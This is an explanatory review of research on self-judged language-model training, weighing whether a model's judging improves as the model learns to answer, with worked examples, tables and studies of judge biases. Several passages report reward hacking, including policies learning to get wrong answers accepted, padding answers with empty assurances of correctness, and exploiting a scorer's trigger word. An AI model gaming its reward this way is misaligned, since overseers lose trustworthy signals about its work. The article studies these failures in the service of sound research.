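# Whether a language-model judge improves as the model it trains becomes more capable

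## How a model is trained on its own judgments

A language model produces text piece by piece, according to probabilities determined by its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection, then train it further on its own answers. In this second stage, the model answers a question, the answer receives a score, and the weights are changed slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores have usually come from people who compare answers, or from a second model trained on those people's choices. In mathematics and programming, they can come from an answer key or a test suite instead. But people are slow and expensive, and many questions have no answer key.

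In self-judged training, a model is prompted to grade its own answers, and those grades replace an outside scorer's as the training signal. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave the main reason for hoping that this works. A separate grader that is trained once on human choices and then frozen cannot improve along with the model it trains, but a model that grades itself might, and oversight would then improve as the model becomes more capable. Researchers disagree about whether self-grading models do become better judges, partly because "a better judge" can refer to several different measurements.

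The model produces answers as the *policy* and also acts as the *judge*, which scores an answer or chooses the better of two.

### One round of training

The details vary between experiments, but the order of the steps hardly does. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models from the open Qwen3 family on grade-school arithmetic problems in rounds like this:

1. The policy answers each of 128 questions four times. It picks its words partly at random, so the four answers differ.
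2. The judge reads the question and one answer, and returns a score. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
3. For each question, a script pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one. If the judge accepted all four answers, or none, the question yields no pair.
4. A training algorithm changes the weights so that the model becomes likelier to write the accepted answer and less likely to write the rejected one.
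5. The updated model goes back to step 1.

Yuan and colleagues used a finer scale in their original version. Their judge scored each answer out of five three times, and they averaged the scores. They then paired the answer that had the highest average with the one that had the lowest, dropping ties.

A judge is *reference-free* if it sees the question and the answer but no correct answer to compare with. This makes wrong answers harder to detect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, twice each. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials without a reference solution, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included one. The sample is tiny and GPT-4 is now an old model, but self-judged training normally uses a reference-free judge.

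### From verdicts to weights

Two families of algorithm use a judge's verdicts to update a model's weights. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a reference copy of the model saved before the update. Let m be the log of (new probability ÷ reference probability) for the preferred answer, minus the same quantity for the rejected answer. Training minimises −log σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round have the largest effect on the update. DPO needs no separate model to predict scores.

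Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. In the common group-relative version, the policy writes several answers to one question, the judge scores each, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If the judge accepts one answer out of four, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and the accepted answer gets +0.75 while each of the others gets −0.25. Many versions also divide these results by the spread of the scores. The score doesn't have to be a yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) asks the judge "Is the answer correct?" and uses the log of the probability the judge gives to "Yes" as the score.

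Both methods learn only from differences in the judge's scores for answers to the same question. A judge that accepts every answer does no direct harm, but the model learns nothing from it because every update is zero. A judge does harm when it scores some wrong answers above right ones.

### Judges that change and judges that stay fixed

If the judge and the policy share weights, every update to the policy also changes the judge. The alternative is a *frozen judge*, whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains. It can be a snapshot of the policy from the start of the run or a different model.

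Rentschler and Roberts compared a judge that changed along with the policy against a frozen snapshot of the starting model. They used a Qwen3 model of about 4 billion weights and GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. With the changing judge, the policy went from roughly 30% right to over 90%, and the frozen judge gave much the same result. This is only weak evidence against the idea that judging improves along with answering, because on problems this easy the untrained snapshot may already have judged well enough to leave no room for improvement.

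Even when the judge's weights are frozen, its error rate can change because the policy's answers change during training. A judge that was reliable at first may therefore become unreliable.

### Measuring a judge

*Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's verdict matches a trusted label, such as an answer key or a human ranking. It depends heavily on which answers are in the test. For example, if 80% of them are right, a judge that accepts every answer is 80% accurate. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using only pairs in which exactly one answer is right and counting how often the judge picks it.

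When the judge grades single answers, the usual remedy is to measure two rates separately. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Subtracting the second from the first gives the judge's *discrimination*, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts everything or tosses a coin.

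*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses group-relative reinforcement learning with a scorer that makes mistakes. On average, the push toward a right answer exceeds the push toward a wrong one by the scorer's discrimination divided by the spread of the scores. The policy therefore improves, slowly or quickly, if discrimination is above zero, drifts if it is zero, and comes to favour wrong answers if it is below zero. In an experiment that trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted test results, the change from improvement to decline came at zero discrimination, as predicted.

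Their analysis assumes that mistakes fall at random among right answers and among wrong ones. But judges often err in patterns, which a policy can learn. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty scorers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment it describes, the scorer wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger "python". The policy found the trigger, and its accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean scorer.

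Researchers often find three systematic errors in language-model judges. *Position bias* is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *Length bias*, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to choose its own answer over another model's. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured all three on one scale, using pairs that an unbiased judge should call a tie, such as two identical answers, or an answer and a padded version of it. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer that is first, longer or the judge's own, minus the share for the other answer. A judge that picks the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, picks the shorter in 20 and calls 20 ties has a length bias of +0.4.

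A strong model's own answer is often the better one, so a judge that prefers its own answer may be right. Chen and colleagues therefore measured *harmful self-preference*, which is how often a judge chose its own answer on questions where that answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

Some of these biases may do more damage in the loop than others. Showing each pair in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues recommended, exposes most position effects. Length bias is more dangerous because the answers in a group differ in length, so the policy can raise its score by writing more. Self-preference has a less direct effect. All the answers in a group come from the same model, so a bonus that applies equally to all of them cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average. If the loop uses a pass mark, as Zhou's does, the bonus remains and can raise wrong answers above the mark.

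### What "the judge improves" can mean

The claim that a judge improves can mean that it becomes more accurate on a fixed test. Researchers collect a set of answers with trusted labels and run each new version of the judge on it. Yuan and colleagues tested their judge this way, against human rankings held out of training. Such a test takes few resources and makes versions easy to compare. But the answers never change, and the policy may have stopped writing answers like them long ago.

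Improvement can also mean that the judge gets better at separating correct from incorrect answers produced by the current policy, which is the ability the next update depends on. Measuring this requires drawing fresh answers at each stage of training, labeling them with an outside check (a signal of correctness that does not come from the judge), and recalculating the judge's discrimination.

A better judge can also mean one that is harder to exploit. Training searches for answers that score well, so it may find a weakness that ordinary answers rarely expose, even in a judge that sorts those answers correctly. Testing for this means training a policy against the judge for a long time while tracking true quality separately. If the score rises and the quality does not, the policy is *reward hacking*. When Rentschler and Roberts extended their self-judged runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy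 fell sharply, and the answers filled up with empty assurances that they were correct.

The share of accepted answers that are right can rise even as the judge gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the policy gets 40 questions in 100 right. The judge accepts 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 67% of the answers it accepts are right. Later the policy gets 80 in 100 right, but its remaining mistakes are harder to spot, and the judge accepts 90% of those too. It now accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 80% of the answers it accepts are right, although it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

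| | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's answers that are right | 40% | 80% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 90% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 67% | 80% |
| Judge accuracy on the policy's answers | 78% | 74% |
| Discrimination | 0.6 | 0 |

The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 67% to 80%, but this rise does not come from better judging, because 80% of the policy's answers are now right without any filtering. Filtering used to add 27 percentage points, a gain researchers call the generation-verification gap, and now adds none. If the judge had kept its old error rates, 92% of the accepted answers would have been right. Judge accuracy changes little, because most answers are now right and the judge accepts most answers. If the judge is frozen and tested only on the early policy's answers, its accuracy is 78%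 before and after, since neither the judge nor the test has changed.

The numbers are invented, but a real experiment produced similar ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one fixed judge, Qwen2.5-72B, grade maths answers from many models. It accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, whereas strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

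No one had trained those stronger answers to please that judge, so the comparison tests sorting but not resistance. The 2026 self-play experiment on arithmetic does bear on resistance. Zhou had a frozen copy of the 4-billion-weight starting model judge the policy's wrong answers before and after a round of self-judged training. The policy made about as many mistakes after the round as before, but the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. Zhou had deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by suppressing its step-by-step reasoning, which left many mistakes for training to work on.

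## The view that the judge improves along with the model

The judge in that experiment was frozen. On the most hopeful view of self-judged training, the judge should not be frozen, because judging is one more instruction-following task. The model reads a question and an answer, applies some criteria and gives a score. A model that gets better at following instructions in general should therefore get better at judging, even if nobody trains it to judge. Yuan and colleagues compared this to how training a model on many tasks at once helps it with each of them. They used a single model as both judge and policy so that gains in one role could carry over to the other.

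The other half of the argument is that a frozen judge may limit how much the policy can improve. Once the judge can no longer tell the policy's better answers from its worse ones, the policy can learn nothing more from the judge's scores. A judge that is still learning might raise this limit, because each round would produce a better judge, which would choose better training pairs for the next round.

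Comparisons between models make the idea plausible. Chen and colleagues found that models which answer more questions correctly also tend to judge more accurately, and Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, which trains a model on AI judgments of harmfulness, found that larger models were better at picking the less harmful of two answers. Some evidence also suggests that the two skills overlap within one model. In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026), reinforcement learning on ranking candidate programs raised a model's ranking score from 70.1 to 76.3 and the share of problems it solved at the first attempt from 65.4% to 68.5%. But that training rewarded good ranking directly, and the model's answers improved as a result. For the judge to improve along with the model, its judging would have to improve when it is trained to answer using its own verdicts.

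### The original experiment

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, began with the base version of Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights that had not been trained to follow instructions. Their seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the replies. It consisted of 3,200 questions with top-ranked human answers, which taught the model to answer, and 1,630 worked examples of judging. Open Assistant contains rankings but no scores out of five or written justifications, so the researchers trained a model on the questions and answers and had it write the scores and justifications. They kept an evaluation only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

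The prompt tells the judge to score each answer out of five by adding up points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering the question's basic elements. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it, and a fifth for being expert, with nothing superfluous. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total.

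The experiment produced three models in sequence:

- M1 is the base model after ordinary fine-tuning on both parts of the seed data.
- M2 is M1 after DPO on 3,964 pairs of answers that M1 had written and judged.
- M3 is M2 after DPO on 6,942 pairs that M2 had written and judged.

For each new question, the current model wrote four answers and scored them. A separate, fixed model wrote the questions.

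The answers improved by most measures. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% for M1 to 15.4% for M2 and 20.4% for M3. In direct comparisons with M2 on 256 other prompts, M3 won 47.7%, lost 12.5% and tied the rest. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and found the same trend. Mathematics and logical reasoning benefited least, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. Yuan and colleagues inferred that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

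The judge helped by contrasting good answers with bad ones. When the model instead learned to imitate 11,254 of its own top-scored answers, with no rejected answers for comparison, it did no better than a model trained only on the human answers.

### How much the judge improved

Yuan and colleagues tested each model's judging on held-out answers that also came from Open Assistant. The first column of results below is for a model trained on the answering examples but not the judging examples.

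| Agreement with human rankings | Answering examples only | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked top | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Questions with every answer in the same order | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

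Agreement on pairs rose by 16.6 percentage points, 13.6 from the judging examples and 3.0 from the two rounds of self-training. The judging examples had been filtered using human rankings before any self-judged training began. The rank correlations rose more during self-training, with Spearman's rising by 0.070, compared with 0.026 from the judging examples. So self-training helped the judge somewhat. All five measures improved from M1 to M2. From M2 to M3, three rose, one stayed level and one fell.

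The later gains are also small for a test of this size. Pairwise accuracy rose 1.7 points in one round and 1.3 in the next. The test had 541 examples and an average of 2.85 answers per question. If each example is one graded answer, that makes roughly 500 pairs, which gives an 80% score a sampling error of nearly two points. Testing every model on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but not enough to establish a trend from two gains.

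The wording of the prompt mattered far more than self-training did. With the additive prompt, the model trained without judging examples ordered 65.1% of pairs as people had. With an earlier prompt that asked it to choose one of five described grades of quality, the same model ordered only 26.6% of pairs as people had, and its scores correlated negatively with the human rankings. A score on this test therefore depends on how well a model handles a particular wording as well as on how well it distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

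A run without the judging examples is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model learns to judge simply by learning to follow instructions. The model in that run often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give mostly converged on 4. It yielded 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, against 3,964 and 6,942 in the main run. Its answers still improved, but they remained far worse than the main run's.

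Another weakness, common to fixed tests, is that the human-written answers stayed the same while the average length of the model's own answers on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. The table does not measure whether M3 could rank four of its own long answers, as a fourth round would have required. The growth in length also makes the win rates harder to interpret, because GPT-4, the grader, may have favored longer answers. Yuan and colleagues named length as a possible factor.

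They also called the results preliminary, expected the improvement to saturate in realistic settings, and noted that they had run three rounds in a single setting. They left open how the effect would scale with more rounds or with stronger or weaker models, and whether reward hacking could occur.

Experiments with smaller models have been less encouraging. According to *CREAM* (2024), gains in models of around 7 billion parameters can fade after several rounds, possibly because bias builds up in the scores. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Zhou, Guo and colleagues applied the original method to Mistral-7B and compared the model's verdicts as a judge with the preferences implied by its DPO training, which favor the answer whose probability rose more relative to the reference copy. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about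 as often as they would by chance.

The disagreement was just as common on pairs the model had already trained on. The implied preference on those pairs should largely match the previous judge's labels, so the new judge seems to have disagreed with the previous one about half the time. The researchers offered two explanations. The new judge may be better, in which case many of the labels used in the previous round were wrong. Or it may not have improved as hoped, because nothing in the training teaches judging directly.

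### Judging mathematics one step at a time

The original method did little to improve performance in mathematics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, attributed to scoring whole solutions. In their check, GPT-4o's scores for complete solutions agreed with human evaluation at a rate of 0.32, while its choices between two candidate next steps agreed at 0.88. In their version, the policy therefore writes six candidates for the next step of a solution, and the judge compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step and forms a DPO training pair with the candidate that has the fewest. The process then repeats from the new step.

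They applied this to the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. Both models first learned from 28,889 step-by-step solutions and about 4,200 judging examples. OpenAI's o1 wrote the judgments, and the researchers kept those that agreed with a separate step-scoring model. Both models then went through three rounds of self-judged training. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for the smaller model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the larger. With whole-solution scoring instead, the smaller model gained 1.2 points and the larger lost 1.3.

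Judging followed a different course. On 500 held-out comparisons of steps, accuracy was as follows:

| | Before any training | After the judging examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 57.2% | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 72B model | 73.4% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.6% |

In the later columns, judging dips slightly and then recovers by only two or three comparisons out of 500. Zhang and colleagues associate the recovery with growing mathematical ability. The simpler reading is that both models learned to judge from a stronger model's examples, and that their judging then stayed level through three rounds of training on something else while their answers improved. The test may also have been too easy to show further progress, since both models were above 90% before the self-judged rounds began.

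### Whether a changing judge removes a ceiling

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B with reinforcement learning while a frozen copy of the same model marked each answer correct or incorrect. The judge saw only the question and the final answer, so the model being trained couldn't sway it with commentary.

Their first task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, it could write (7 × 3) − 2. They tried four judging prompts. Under three of them, the policy found ways to get wrong answers accepted, and its reward diverged from its true accuracy. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, training went about as well as it did with a program checking the answers, and both runs gained roughly 20%. The researchers could tell which prompt was safe because a program can check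 Countdown answers, and the four runs would have been much harder to tell apart on a task without such a program.

On simple integrals, the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates were each around 10%. The false-positive rate rose slowly during training, yet the policy kept improving, as expected while discrimination stays well above zero. For a harder task, the model trained on practice problems it had generated and was then tested on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. Its score rose 8 points to 43%, a gain of fewer than two of the exam's 20 problems, and then plateaued. Simonds and colleagues thought the frozen judge probably caused the plateau and suggested updating the judge and policy together, but they didn't test this.

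Another of their results complicates this explanation. With GPT-4o as the judge and a stronger 7-billion-weight model as the policy, the score rose from 50% to 67% and was still rising when they stopped to save money. GPT-4o itself scores 42% on the exam, so a frozen judge can support a large gain even when it is worse at the task than its policy. GPT-4o was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt and harder to fool than the small judge. The researchers concluded from this that judges become more reliable as models become more capable. But they compared only two judges, and neither changed during training. Simonds and colleagues left open whether policies learn to exploit judges faster than judges learn to resist.

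Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote specific grading criteria, about 11 per conversation. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the points add up to the reward. On the hardest questions, with GPT-4.1 as the final grader, the untrained model scored 0.147. Training with a frozen copy of the model as the judge raised the score to 0.446, and training with a judge that changed along with the model raised it to 0.486 in one run and 0.500 in another. Rentschler and Roberts had found no such advantage on GSM8K, whose problems are much easier.

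It is less clear that better judging produced the difference. Ye and colleagues stated that the trained model "becomes a stronger grader", but the gain they tabulated was from 0.670 to 0.675 on a measure of agreement with physicians, and it came from the run with the frozen judge. Changing the randomness of the judge's word choice moved the same measure between 0.668 and 0.671. They reported that in the run with the changing judge, grading ability rose and fell with the length of the model's responses. The physicians' criteria also specified what a good answer must contain, which left much less for the judge to decide.

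The strongest evidence for a ceiling comes from *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026), which trained two copies of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model against each other, one writing difficult tasks and the other answering them, while a judge scored the answers. Progress levelled off after three rounds with a frozen judge, but the answering model improved through all ten rounds when the judge was updated every round. It finished 1.7 points ahead of the frozen-judge run on benchmarks with checkable answers and 4.4 points ahead on open-ended ones. The updated judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a fixed test, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, mostly because of gains on pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

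This judge, however, was a separate model that outputs a number instead of text, and Chu and colleagues trained it on fresh pairs of answers in every round. They labeled the pairs by how each answer was produced. An answer from the model trained to answer counted as better than one from the model trained to write tasks, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks counted as better than one written in a single attempt. They kept the judge's own scores out of the labels because those scores could reinforce its biases. *J-Zero* supports the claim that a frozen judge can hold a policy back, but the judge that removed this limit improved through its own training in judging, not simply through the policy's progress.

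### What the convergence proof covers

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to explain mathematically why repeated rounds help. Their "self-reward" is the log of the probability that the current model gives to an answer, r(y | x) = log π(y | x), where x is the question, y the answer and π the model. An answer scores highly if the model was already likely to write it. The method does not prompt the model for a written judgement.

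The goal of each round is a model that earns a high average reward while staying close to the current one. The exact solution raises every answer's probability to some power above 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the most probable answer becomes more probable whether or not it is correct. For example, if the power is 2 and a model gives the only two possible answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, these become 69% and 31% after one round, and 84% and 16% after two.

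The theorems describe how reliably this happens when the model learns from a limited sample. They depend on κ₀, the average over questions of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its most likely answer. If that probability is 10% on every question, κ₀ is 10. A single round based on n sampled pairs can fail badly when κ₀ is large compared with n. After T rounds, the share of questions on which the model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most on the order of

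(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its top answer on any question, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the next most likely one. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues took this to show that iteration overcomes a poor starting model. The first term doesn't shrink with more rounds, although larger samples reduce the whole bound.

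The definition of c limits how much the result can explain. Because c also covers the starting model, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, so the term that shrinks with extra rounds is never larger than the one that remains. Extra rounds can therefore improve this bound by at most a factor of two.

More importantly for self-judged training, the bound concerns the model's confidence in its most likely answer, not whether that answer is correct. This kind of sharpening raises accuracy on questions where the most likely answer is right and lowers it where that answer is wrong.

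## The view that judging must be trained as a skill of its own

In the original loop, every training pair consists of two answers, so training rewards the model for answering well and never directly for judging well. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on the original method, saw this as the loop's main limitation. They argued that if answering improves but judging does not, the policy soon stops improving or learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. They still thought that a better judge would lead to a better policy, but they did not expect judging to improve as a by-product of training on answers, so they trained it directly.

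Training a judge with DPO requires deciding which of two judgments is better. Wu and colleagues had the model itself decide.

### A judge of judgments

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the original experiment. One model then played three roles in each round:

1. As policy, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 questions.
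2. As judge, it scores every answer 11 times, using the original five-point prompt. The average is the answer's score.
3. For each question, a script picks out the answer whose 11 scores vary most, since this is where the judge is least certain.
4. As *meta-judge*, the model reads the question, that answer, the scoring rules and two of the 11 judgments, and decides which judgment is more accurate. It compares each pair of judgments twice, with the order swapped.
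5. The script turns the wins into a rating for each judgment. The judgments with the highest and lowest ratings form a training pair, unless the winner is too long.
6. DPO trains the model on the pairs of judgments together with ordinary pairs of answers.

The ratings are Elo scores, as used in chess. If judgments m and n have ratings εₘ and εₙ, the modelled probability that m wins is 1 / (1 + e^−(εₘ − εₙ)), and the script finds the ratings that best fit the recorded wins. A win counts for less if the judgment was shown in the position that wins more often. For example, if judgments shown first win 60% of all contests, a win by the judgment shown first counts as 0.4 and a win by the one shown second counts as 0.6.

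Wu and colleagues also changed how the loop pairs answers, to counter length bias. A parameter ρ sets how close two answers' scores must be for the answers to count as equally good. Suppose the seven scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4. The script picks the shortest answer in the top 40% of that range, from 4.4 up, as the preferred one, and the longest answer in the bottom 40%, from 4.2 down, as the rejected one. With ρ at 0, it pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

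None of these steps compares a judgment with a trusted label. The only outside information about judging comes at the start, from examples filtered using human rankings. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many self-trained judges still rely on some human input, such as supervised examples, human-written questions or a human-defined scoring format.

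### What judge training added to the answers

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This win rate rose from 22.9% for the original Llama model to 39.4% after four rounds. Wu and colleagues also ran the loop with length control but no judge training and reached 35.5%, so judge training accounts for at most about 4 of the 16.5 points gained.

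The table sets the win rates beside three tests of judging, which the next part explains.

| | Length-controlled win rate | Agreement on pairs labelled by GPT-4 | Agreement on self-chosen pairs, without ties | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 22.9% | 56.0% | 61.0% | 62.8% |
| After the judging examples | 25.5% | 51.5% | 73.5% | 63.2% |
| **No judge training:** round 1 | 26.9% | 56.5% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
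| Round 2 | 30.4% | 52.7% | 60.0% | 64.1% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 55.7% | 72.7% | 60.2% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 53.0% | 78.4% | 61.5% |
| **With judge training:** round 1 | 27.9% | 56.5% | 68.8% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 32.7% | 55.1% | 72.3% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 35.5% | 58.6% | 76.8% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 39.4% | 57.4% | 79.3% | 63.0% |

Most of the 4-point lead appeared in round 4, even though Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in rounds 1 and 2. After round 3, the run with judge training was just 0.6 points ahead. In round 4, both runs learned only from pairs of answers. A better judge could have chosen better pairs in that round, but the runs also differed in their length-control setting, ρ, which was 0.4 with judge training and 0.1 without. Raising ρ to 0.3 in the run without judge training brought that run only to 35.8%, so the round 4 setting probably does not explain the gap, although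 the settings had differed since round 2.

Judge training did not remove the preference for long answers either. To keep answers near 2,000 characters in the run with judge training, Wu and colleagues had to raise ρ to 0.32 in round 2 and 0.4 in round 4. The run without it stayed near that length with ρ at 0 for three rounds and 0.1 in the fourth. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, the run with judge training finished at 29.1% and the run without it at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

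### How much better the judge became

For one test, the original Llama model wrote two answers to each question and GPT-4 chose the better. Wu and colleagues kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 chose the same answer regardless of which came first. With ties counted as half, the judge agreed with GPT-4 on 56.0% of these pairs before any training, 51.5% after learning from the judging examples, and 57.4% after four rounds of training. Random guessing would score 50%. The overall gain is only two or three pairs, which is within the test's sampling error of nearly four percentage points. Most of the rise from 51.5% only made up for the earlier loss.

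Agreement with GPT-4 is much higher on pairs the judge chose itself. The judge scored seven answers to each question, again from the original Llama model, and GPT-4 compared the judge's highest-scored answer with its lowest. Excluding ties, the trained judge agreed with GPT-4 on 79.3% of pairs, but the judge with no judge training agreed on 78.4%. With ties counted as half, the figures were 64.5% and 64.4%. The difference between the two sets of figures implies that about half of all pairs were ties.

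Wu and colleagues emphasised the 12-point lead that judge training gave on this test after round 2. The lead arose because the run without judge training fell from 73.5% to 60.0%, though it later recovered. The trained judge slipped from 73.5% to 72.3% over its two rounds of training, then climbed to 79.3% over two rounds in which the model learned only to answer. Judge training may have prevented a temporary decline. Both runs later improved, which fits the view that Wu and colleagues had set out to correct, that a judge can improve as the model learns to answer.

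The test on self-chosen pairs is more relevant than most because it resembles the way the loop builds training pairs. But a judge that picks its own pairs can score well by choosing answers that are easy to tell apart. And because the original Llama model wrote all the answers, the test does not measure whether the judge could rank the round 4 policy's answers.

The judge's agreement with human rankings rose and then fell. On 190 questions from Open Assistant with 580 human-written answers, it matched them 63.2% of the time before the loop, 66.6% after round 2 and 63.0% after round 4. The preprint, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), acknowledged that the gain had not lasted. It suggested that the model's own answers had become too unlike human ones, and added that the judge had improved little at judging answers from other sources. The published version omits both remarks.

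### How bias grew inside the loop

When two judgments scored the same answer differently, the meta-judge chose the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time in round 1 and 98% of the time in round 2.

A meta-judge that favors higher scores can make the judge less accurate. If some judgments give a mediocre answer 3 points and others give it 5, the 3 is probably more accurate, but the meta-judge will choose the 5, and DPO then trains the judge to write more judgments like it. Wu and colleagues measured the judge's average score on answers from the original Llama model throughout, so the answers had not improved, yet the average rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 over two rounds.

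Raising every score equally would do no harm if the scale had no upper limit, but it ends at 5, so the score differences used for training shrink as scores approach the top. The judge began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asks for whole points, and this restored some of the lost distinctions.

Position bias grew as well. The meta-judge chose the judgment shown first in 44% of comparisons in round 1 and 68% in round 2. When both judgments gave the same score, the figure rose from 48% to 88%. Comparing each pair in both orders limits the harm, since a meta-judge that always picks the first judgment then gives each judgment one win. But this doesn't reduce the bias towards high scores, because changing a judgment's position doesn't change the score it gave.

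Wu and colleagues designed their method to keep the judge improving, but they stopped training the judge after round 2. They wrote that position bias had hindered further improvement in round 3, and that rising scores had made the judge worse at telling answers apart.

Adding a model to judge the meta-judge would probably not help if the two shared the same weights and therefore many of the same errors. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared biases among the field's unsolved problems. In one comparison it reviews, meta-judges were about as robust to bias as single judges, with a modest improvement on position bias.

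### Rewarding a judge for consistency

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) removed the meta-judge and rewarded the judge for judgments that were consistent with each other. It trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning and used no judging examples.

For each question, the model writes four answers and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and this share also determines its rank among the four. The reward for a judgment is +1 if the preferred answer ranks above the other, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if the two are level. If A beats B in three of their four comparisons and ranks above it overall, the three judgments for A earn +1 and the one for B earns −1. To limit length bias, the reward for answers counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and gives more credit to shorter winners.

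The length-controlled win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. When Ou and colleagues removed the judge's reward, the win rate reached only 54.5%, so more than two-thirds of the gain depended on training the judge. This supports judge training more strongly than the Meta-Rewarding results do. With the judge's reward alone, the win rate fell slightly to 51.5%, so training the model to judge consistently did not by itself improve its answers.

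They also reran Meta-Rewarding on Qwen3-8B without the human-filtered judging examples. Its win rate reached 54.7% after one round, then gradually fell to 52.5% after four, almost the same as the untrained model's. The missing examples may explain this, but Qwen3-8B is also stronger than the original model, with less room for easy gains.

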